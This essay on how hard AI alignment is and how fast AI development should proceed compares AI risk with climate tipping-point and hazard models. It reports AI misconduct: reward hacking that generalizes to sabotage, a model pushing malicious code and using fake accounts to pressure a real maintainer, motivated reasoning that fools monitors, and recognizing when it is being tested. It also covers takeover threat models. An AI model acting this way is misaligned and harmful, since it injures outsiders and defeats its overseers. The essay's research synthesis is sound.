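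Byrnes traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much people supervise the system. If people keep choosing and checking what a system learns from, they can correct its goals as well as its skills. If it learns mostly on its own, as humans did when they developed science, its skills can grow without anyone checking its goals. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. On this account, where any threshold lies would depend on how developers train their systems as well as on how capable the systems are, whereas no one can choose where an ice sheet tips.

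### A first attempt that has to succeed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can test alignment methods only on systems too weak to take control of the world, but that the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so, because if they fail, nobody will be able to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't reach the probe to repair it after launch, and many probes have been lost to faults that no test revealed.

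This is mainly a claim about consequences. It becomes a claim about difficulty if systems behave differently once they can take control. They might, because a system with goals that people would reject gains nothing by rebelling while people can still stop it, and good behavior may earn it more freedom. Once rebellion would succeed, that reason for good behavior disappears. Its conduct could then change abruptly even if its goals had been the same for years and its capability had grown smoothly. The threshold would also depend on the world's defenses, since better security raises the capability a system needs to succeed.

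In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, but argues that researchers can learn a good deal before then. Weak systems can fail in ways that resemble the dangerous failures of stronger ones. For example, a coding system might deceive its overseer to get a better score long before it could gain anything by breaking out of a data center. Researchers can produce such failures on purpose, test remedies, and see which keep working as systems improve.

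Christiano's reply is about what science can find out, and he has little optimism about what people will do with the findings. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. There may be no clear alarm beforehand, and the world might respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger. A developer can also leave a failure unfixed and keep going if the system is still useful. So the danger could be great even if alignment becomes harder gradually.

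The reply works only if the failures that matter show up earlier in weaker forms. This is plausible for cheating and careless harm, but less plausible for a system that behaves well only because it has worked out that it can't yet win, since a much weaker system couldn't work that out.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticizes another of the book's central arguments. Carlsmith's approach is to control both what systems want and what they can do, well enough that people can use their labor safely. This requires less than giving a system a full set of human values, since the system only has to avoid seeking control in the situations it actually meets. If each generation of systems also helps align the next, no single step needs to be large.

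Alignment could still fail even if it were only moderately difficult throughout. If the methods that worked on one generation of AI have a 2 percent chance of failing on the next, the chance of at least one failure over ten new generations is about 18 percent. On the gradual view, such failures may be small at first, and people may notice them.

### Oversight as the capability gap grows

The plan to have each generation help align the next requires weaker systems, or people, to supervise stronger ones. Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured how the success of such oversight changes with the gap between the two sides in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a game and gave each side an Elo score, the rating that chess players use. If the system's score in the game is g points above the overseer's, then:

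Chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the scores are equal. Its chance of winning falls smoothly as its score drops further behind, to 24 percent at a gap of 200 points, 9 percent at 400 and 1 percent at 800.

In the model used by Engels and colleagues, a system's score in a particular game is flat while its general capability is too low for it to play properly, then rises linearly with capability, and finally levels off. An overseer's chances of winning can therefore start to fall at a fairly definite point, when its opponent begins to improve at the game and the overseer does not.

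They also studied a chain of overseers, in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. At a gap of 400 points in general capability, the best chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 percent in a social deception game, 10 percent in a game about finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4 percent in a war strategy game.

These results are some evidence against a threshold, because oversight got worse smoothly and researchers could measure the decline in weak systems. But the success rates are low, and a smooth decline can look abrupt to a developer who takes large steps. If a developer's systems gain 400 points on a fixed overseer between releases, the overseer's chance of success falls from 50 to 9 percent. Researchers also assigned the systems their roles in these games, so the results show how well an overseer can catch an opponent that is trying to win, but not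 whether a real system would try.

### Sudden changes during training

Other experiments have found abrupt changes in alignment, but these occurred during the training of a single model, not between one level of capability and the next.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and error on real programming tasks in which the cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, its scores also rose sharply on tests of other kinds of misbehavior, including whether it would sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to do those things.

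Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained small models on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and the models began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers found that both what the models had learned and how they behaved changed abruptly partway through training.

So alignment can break down suddenly and across many areas at once, which makes a jump between generations of systems more plausible. But the experiments also support Christiano's view, since the failures appeared in models weak enough to study safely. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple way to limit the damage. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent.

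Ordinary safety training worked less well. After training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but continued to misbehave in longer tasks it carried out on its own. This failure happened on a small scale and without a sharp rise in capability.

### Attacks by models of different strength

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, came across a similar failure by accident. In July 2026, it asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The test had real internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts actions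 outside the intended scope that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models were off.

To find out how widespread this was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each, earlier attempts to hack the permitted target had failed, and the researchers recorded whether the model then attacked third parties. They also read the models' reasoning in the runs where they did not.

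| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
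| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The attack rate of OpenAI's GPT models rises from 0 to 7 to 32 percent as they become more capable. This could mean that alignment is rapidly becoming harder, or that the models are becoming better able to attack. According to the reasons in the last column, GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it had met practical obstacles to an attack or expected to meet them. If a model would attack in 60 percent of runs if it faced no obstacles, and its chance of getting past them rose from 0 to 50 percent, its attack rate would rise from 0 to 30 percent with no change in alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think that growing capability may partly explain the increases, both among the OpenAI models and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

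This complicates both sides of the debate. GPT-5.5's record of zero attacks was little evidence of what it would do with more ability, so a developer who looked only at completed attacks could have met a jump without warning. But the earlier stages did give warning. Every model often investigated outsiders as possible targets, and all except Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on one. That fits Christiano's expectation that weaker systems will show the problem first, provided that people can still read and trust the models' reasoning.

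There are signs that this may not last. In a second set of experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the moment before its original attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to its task notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. All tool responses were simulated. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still went ahead in every run. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

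Mythos 5's justifications were often poor. It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. It even treated the year on the system clock, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the year was correct. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect, on indirect evidence, that training may reward models for reaching conclusions that help them finish a task.

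Such reasoning can defeat oversight even when the model doesn't intend to deceive, because the reasoning available to a monitor contains an argument that everything is fine. Anthropic had already concluded that, for this reason, its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a separate incident.

The gap between what Mythos 5 said about an attack and what it did resembles MacDiarmid's finding about conversations and longer tasks. Five other models showed the same gap, although in some it shrank or vanished when the researchers changed the question. Alignment training seems to carry over imperfectly from answering questions to doing long, difficult work, which models are becoming more capable of doing. This is evidence for the kind of failure Soares describes, but not for a sharp turn, because the failure varied in degree across models and was much rarer in some later ones.

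### Why a quiet test is weaker evidence than a quiet temperature

The Claude models listed below Mythos 5 in the table came out later and almost never attacked. If better training is the reason, developers found a serious failure and largely fixed it within months, which would strongly support the gradual view. But the later models also suspected an alignment test more often. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time, and the later models identified one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

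To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is badly misaligned. A misaligned model would misbehave in 10 percent of runs if it didn't recognize the test, and never if it did. The developer does 50 runs and sees no misbehavior.

| Share of tests that a misaligned model recognizes | Chance that it passes all 50 | Developer's remaining belief that the model is misaligned |
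|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 61% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

The clean record is almost conclusive in the first row but provides no evidence in the last, however many runs the developer adds. Opus 5.5 never attempted to deliver an attack in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, that would rule out an attempt rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for situations the model would interpret the same way as the tests.

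In Lemoine and Traeger's model, by contrast, a temperature that the world has reached without tipping remains safe. Ice does not behave differently because scientists are measuring it. The inference is weaker if a crossing may be noticed late, as in Liski and Salanié's model, but each further year without signs of tipping still restores some confidence. If an AI system recognizes every test, further tests without signs of misbehavior restore no confidence. More capable systems tend to be better at recognizing tests, so the evidence may become weakest for the systems that could do the most harm.

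Another difference is that a temperature is the same each time the world returns to it, while two AI systems of similar capability can behave very differently if their training differed. Mythos 5 attacked in 60 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 percent. Whatever caused that difference, a developer can't assume a level of capability is safe just because one system reached it without trouble.

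Models may also mistake reality for a test. A model that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its targets are simulated may do things it would otherwise avoid, so a simulated test can exaggerate how often it would misbehave in real situations. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent attack rate hard to interpret.

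But a model's belief that it is in a simulation can do damage when it is false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In each, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misbehavior seriously even when a model has said its surroundings are simulated.

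An evaluation can also be correct in finding no problem and still miss the next failure. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models. Three months later, AISI's hacking exercise led to the attack on the software maintainer. The two results are compatible because they concern different behavior, and testing covers the failures that someone has thought to look for. By July, AISI had also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

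### How fast the level is changing, and how well anyone can measure it

The size of each step depends on how quickly capability grows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and, on a newer and harder set of tasks, at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. It estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

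Growth at that pace reduces the time available to learn from failures. AISI published its explanation of the July incident about three months after it happened. The time horizon grows by nearly 80 percent in three months, so by then the strongest systems were already well beyond the one involved. Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems that contribute to AI research probably account for most of the increase.

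A steady doubling of the time horizon is evidence against a jump in capability, at least of the kind this measure would detect. It does not rule out a jump in the difficulty of alignment, just as a steady rise in temperature does not rule out a tipping point in an ice sheet. Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI. A model that gets past that stretch will seem to leap forward even if its underlying ability has improved steadily, so some apparent jumps in capability may come from how the time horizon is scaled.

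The growth rate of AI time horizons is much better known than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures after allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest.

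Capability estimates are least certain for the strongest systems. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent range of 8.5 to 55 hours. At the current pace, moving from the bottom of that range to the top would take almost ten months. An AI developer may therefore know neither the threshold nor the precise level of present capabilities, whereas Lemoine and Traeger's planner doesn't know the threshold but always knows the temperature.

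METR's newer tasks are also relevant to Soares's asymmetry between skills that the world corrects and qualities that it doesn't. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs a lot of this kind of judgment, so systems may become able to do harm before they can help prevent it. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the lag could be short.

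## Models and proposals for pacing AI under unknown catastrophe risk

A developer must decide how fast to build its next AI system even if it doesn't know where a threshold lies or exactly how capable its systems are. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this decision using the hazard rates that economists use for environmental catastrophes. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

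The model covers development from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 along the way, slowly at first and then very fast, because better AIs speed up the research that produces their successors.

### State hazard and step hazard

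As in the climate models, state hazard accumulates over time, and step hazard accumulates with each advance. For Gan, state hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, which may act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. The distinction comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses asteroid strikes as an example of state hazard and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of step hazard.

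Gan combines the two in one equation:

Monthly hazard = [ h(F) + k(F) × F′ ] × exp(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, and F′ is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards, for the current model and every later one.

Monthly hazards add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Suppose a lab takes five steps, each with a step hazard of 0.04, and the state hazard is 0.01 a month. With three months per step, H is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, and the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent. With six months per step, H is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, and the probability is 39 percent. Going slower leaves the total step hazard at 0.20 but doubles the total state hazard. If the lab uses the extra time to find methods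 that halve both hazards from the start, however, H falls to 0.25 and the probability to 22 percent.

Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if it produces protection. In one of Gan's runs, the lab cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of its computing power, so development takes 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

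One exception is a 12-month pause at the very start, which lowers the probability by 4.7 points even when safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. Gan warns that this result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the unused computing power that builds up during a pause could add to the risk.

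### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Gan's regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed such a cap in August 2026, giving 1 percent per company per month as an example. The regulator also promises to limit delay, because a rival could overtake a lab that waits too long. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

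In the main scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator must commit to a rule before learning how productive safety research is.

Whether both promises can hold is a matter of arithmetic:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. At that rate, the chance of getting through a single month is 6 percent. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.
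- Reducing it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
- If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes 17.2 months (before rounding).
- Development may last 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

On these figures there is enough time. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, the reduction takes more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both promises. In practice, productivity must be higher than 0.57, because a lab that puts all its resources into safety research never builds the final model.

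A monthly ceiling on hazard also permits more total risk than it seems to. A hazard of 0.0492 sustained for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The best policies in the model do far better only because their hazard stays well below the ceiling until the end.

### Safety research first, development second

The policy that Gan examines most closely starts with a year in which the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research. The lab then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after that year the lab has four times as much and can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for safety research, and customers get nothing until development ends in month 30.

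Both promises hold under this policy as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure uses the productivity originally assumed, so the comparison understates how much the policy reduces the risk. Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

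Better evidence that safety research works would reduce the service value lost by keeping the promises. A regulator who could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed could shorten the first phase to 7.5 months and leave customers more than a third of the computing power afterward. That would reduce five-year service value by 4.1 percent, again with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

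The first phase, which Gan calls learning, differs from the anticipated learning in the climate models. Safety research makes later models less dangerous, but it doesn't tell the regulator where the danger lies, since the regulator knows h and k from the start and never revises the rule. The fall from 75 to 8 percent therefore measures the value of protection and is not evidence that expecting information is a reason to slow down.

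The model does show when protection is most valuable. An extra month of safety research saves roughly:

m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start, A is large and w is tiny, so waiting a month with safety research at the lab's usual level removes 0.117 of total hazard. This reduction shrinks as development proceeds. After month 15.9 of the full-speed path, waiting another month adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the path remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

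Learning first is less attractive if knowledge gained on weak models is less useful for strong ones. If half of that knowledge is lost over the whole stretch and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. With the same loss and no gain in productivity, researching first could keep both promises only if safety research were more productive than the scenario assumes. Gan assumes the loss is gradual. If alignment became abruptly harder at some level, as Soares predicts, much of the knowledge could fail at once, and a year of research on weaker models would protect far less than Gan's model implies.

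### Inputs that nobody has measured

Gan says that the numbers are judgments, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies and the year of permitted delay all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The figure for the productivity of safety research comes indirectly from the same example. The group guessed that strict oversight would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that oversight as a 12-month pause and infers that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a quantity nobody has measured. Gan also assumes an even split between state and step hazard.

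Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites one group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the scenario with lower figures leaves the required productivity unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If full-speed development carried a 10 percent risk and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the final hazard would be about 4 times the ceiling instead of 57. Halving the hazard twice would bring it nearly down to the ceiling and take about six months. The delay needed to meet a given ceiling therefore depends heavily on how dangerous full-speed development is, and forecasters disagree most about that.

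### The same equation in climate models

Two of the climate models fit Gan's equation if temperature, T, takes the place of capability and there is no safety knowledge:

| Model | State hazard | Step hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | None | 1 / (4.27 − T) per degree of new warming |
| DSICE, standard version | 0.0025 × (T − 1) per year | None |
| Gan | h(F) per month | k(F) per unit of capability |

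Step hazard and state hazard have the same practical consequences for AI as for climate. Under pure step hazard, a lab that stops at its present level faces no further danger, just as Lemoine and Traeger's planner can stay at a temperature the world has already survived. Under state hazard, stopping only keeps the danger from growing, and a lab that keeps a dangerous model running long enough will probably suffer a catastrophe.

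The two hazards match less closely than the table suggests. Lemoine and Traeger's step hazard comes from not knowing where a fixed threshold lies. A planner who learned that it was at 3°C could warm the world to 2.9°C without risk. Gan's step hazard could equally be a separate risk with each new AI model, with no threshold to locate in advance. Either kind of hazard gives the same chance of catastrophe along a given path, so the equation cannot distinguish them, but research into where the threshold lies is useful only if there is a fixed threshold to find.

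Neither climate model has a counterpart to safety knowledge, which lets a lab make a given level of capability safer. The planners in those models can reduce the risk only by changing the temperature. However, DSICE's planner can lower the yearly risk by cooling the planet, whereas capability in Gan's model never falls.

### Learning about harms by waiting or by using

Three other models include the kind of learning that matters for climate policy, in which society starts out unsure whether a technology is harmful and later finds out. They differ in where the information comes from.

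In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risk of a new technology by waiting, whether or not anyone uses it. Each sector of their economy can switch to the new technology, which grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If that disaster happens, half of the sectors already using the technology cannot switch back. In their example, society initially gives a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, expects it after 20 years on average. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 percent.

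The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, taking about 40 years to reach every sector. If the technology grows faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because the harm from misuse grows with the technology's power and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result holds only when the potential damage is large. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

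Acemoglu and Lensman attribute the gradual path to learning, but their adoption rule supports only the narrower claim that learning from years without a disaster speeds up later adoption. Whether a sector should switch in a given year depends on the probability of disaster in that year, not on how that probability will change later. A planner with the same 20 percent belief who expected it never to improve would therefore make the same choice in the first year and adopt more slowly afterward. The early caution comes from the danger of being stuck with the new technology when disaster strikes.

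Joshua Gans (a different economist from Li Gan) isolates the effect of learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He compares a planner who may receive news about harms between two periods with one who won't. In the main version, this news comes from using the technology. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

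Suppose full use of a technology brings a gain of 1 per period if it is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 27 percent. The expected result is a loss of 0.08 per period, so a planner who will learn nothing does not adopt it. If adoption is reversible and one period of use shows whether the technology is safe, a planner adopts it fully at once. The expected loss in the first period is still 0.08, but the expected gain in the second is 0.73, because the planner stops if the technology is harmful and has a 73 percent chance of gaining 1 if it is safe.

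If adoption is irreversible, the same planner adopts in about 45 percent of the economy, enough to have a fair chance of discovering harm while limiting how much harm becomes permanent. If the chance of harm is lowered to 20 percent, a planner who will learn nothing adopts fully, because the expected gain is 0.2 per period. One who expects to learn from use limits first-period adoption to two thirds. The prospect of learning therefore reduces adoption in this case, whereas it increases adoption for the more pessimistic planner.

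Gans also considers news that comes with time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and calls it lab learning. The table gives the effect of expected learning on adoption in the first period:

| Source of news | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster or unchanged for pessimists |
| Waiting | Unchanged | Slower for optimists, unchanged for pessimists |

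An optimist here is someone who would adopt without any new information. The results resemble Epstein's finding that irreversibility makes the direction of the effect depend on the details. In addition, early use can itself produce the information.

This probably applies less well to a loss of control, because Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government can notice and respond to. Faster adoption would help people learn about the risk of a catastrophe in time only if smaller failures came first. Christiano expects such failures from AI, and the attack in AISI's hacking exercise may have been one.

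*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The firm learns both from reaching a higher level and from the passage of time. Some side effects, for example, may appear only at large scale and after several years. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares more about the gains or less about the harms than society does.

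Expected learning can therefore favor either slower or faster early development. Waiting keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but advancing produces information that waiting alone would not. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't calculate which effect is larger. Their result concerns a form of regulation in which the regulator works out the path it would choose itself, given what it knows, and uses it to cap how far the firm may go in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as information arrives.

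They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm knows and however strongly its interests diverge from society's in the ways the model allows. The firm will sometimes stay below the cap because it has seen something worrying. The regulator doesn't need to make it go faster, because the firm is less cautious than society, so anything that makes it hold back would make society hold back too. With a fixed tax, the regulator cannot guarantee as good an outcome without knowing how the firm learns.

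Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can also account for protection, the possibility that a harmful technology becomes safe over time through new institutions or safety research. Waiting is then valuable even if the regulator learns nothing new in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the technology becomes safe more slowly the further it has advanced, which strengthens the case for waiting early on.

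### Arguments for limiting delay

Waiting can also reduce the chance of survival. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers a world with state hazard, where the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the current level of technology. If progress stops, the risk continues and catastrophe is eventually certain. If more advanced technology would make the world safe, the total risk depends on how long it takes to get there. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 1 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe is 63 percent if the stage lasts 100 years and 39 percent if it lasts 50.

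They also argue that the future may become safer as people get richer. Richer people value extra consumption less and protecting their lives more, so they will spend more on safety. The yearly risk can then rise and later fall, as some kinds of pollution do when a country develops.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit the argument to cases where progress speeds up evenly in everything that affects risk. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a separate schedule, and developing dangerous technology faster lowers the chance of long-term survival from a positive value to zero. For step hazard, which they call transition risk, running the same experiments earlier doesn't change the risk, but never running the most dangerous ones can reduce it. The later abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is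 typically above zero and may be high. This conclusion weighs against stopping altogether, but it leaves room for slowing one dangerous technology while safety research catches up.

The argument for hurrying through a dangerous period does not apply to climate policy, because nobody expects further warming to make the planet safer. Gan's model does contain a version of this argument, because it assumes that the danger ends when the final AI arrives under human control, for example because that AI can help align its successors. If the danger continues after that, the lab cannot escape it by moving faster.

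Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also counts the people who will die while the world waits. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something and a successful superintelligence might prevent that. On this view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many sets of assumptions, Bostrom's advice is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

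Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that 1 percent of the people now alive die each year, that superintelligence would save the rest if it went well, and that the chance of catastrophe is currently 20 percent. A year's delay then lowers the average person's chance of being saved by 1 percent of 80 percent, or 0.8 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than that. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers it from 75 to 40 percent or less, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should still want a long pause if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but a short one if the research soon stops helping.

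In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a post of the paper, he explains that it leaves out the question of what timing would minimize the risk to humanity as a whole, and that other considerations also affect the best overall timing. Giving weight to future generations would favor more delay, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe and very little from a few years' wait. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom classes the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

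Bostrom's pause is timed differently from Gan's main policy, which puts the safety research first. In Gan's results, stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge fades, which could justify a later pause. The results also show that pausing too late is dangerous, because by then simply keeping the strongest model in operation carries a large risk each month. A lab could reduce that risk by keeping the model out of general use, as Bostrom's advice implies, but a model used only for research can still cause harm, as the failures during hacking tests showed.

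### What would play the part of temperature

Gan cites a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing capability gains could allow another year or two for alignment research and testing. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on November 30 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

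This is close to an adaptive speed limit, except that the cap rises with evidence of safety rather than with time. In terms of Gan's equation, labs could take each step only after building enough safety knowledge. Unlike a fixed timetable, this approach would let them spend longer on a step that needed more protection.

Any such limit needs a scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

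Perplexity = exp( −average of log p )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Models will not reach a perfect score soon, which is an advantage over the many ordinary tests that stop being useful once every leading model gets nearly everything right.

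Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

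That objection matters for safety as well as fairness. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating could make a model misbehave in many other ways. A perplexity limit could therefore steer labs toward a kind of training that can create alignment problems. Capability would keep rising while the regulator's measure registered no progress, so labs would keep taking uncounted steps, each with its step hazard.

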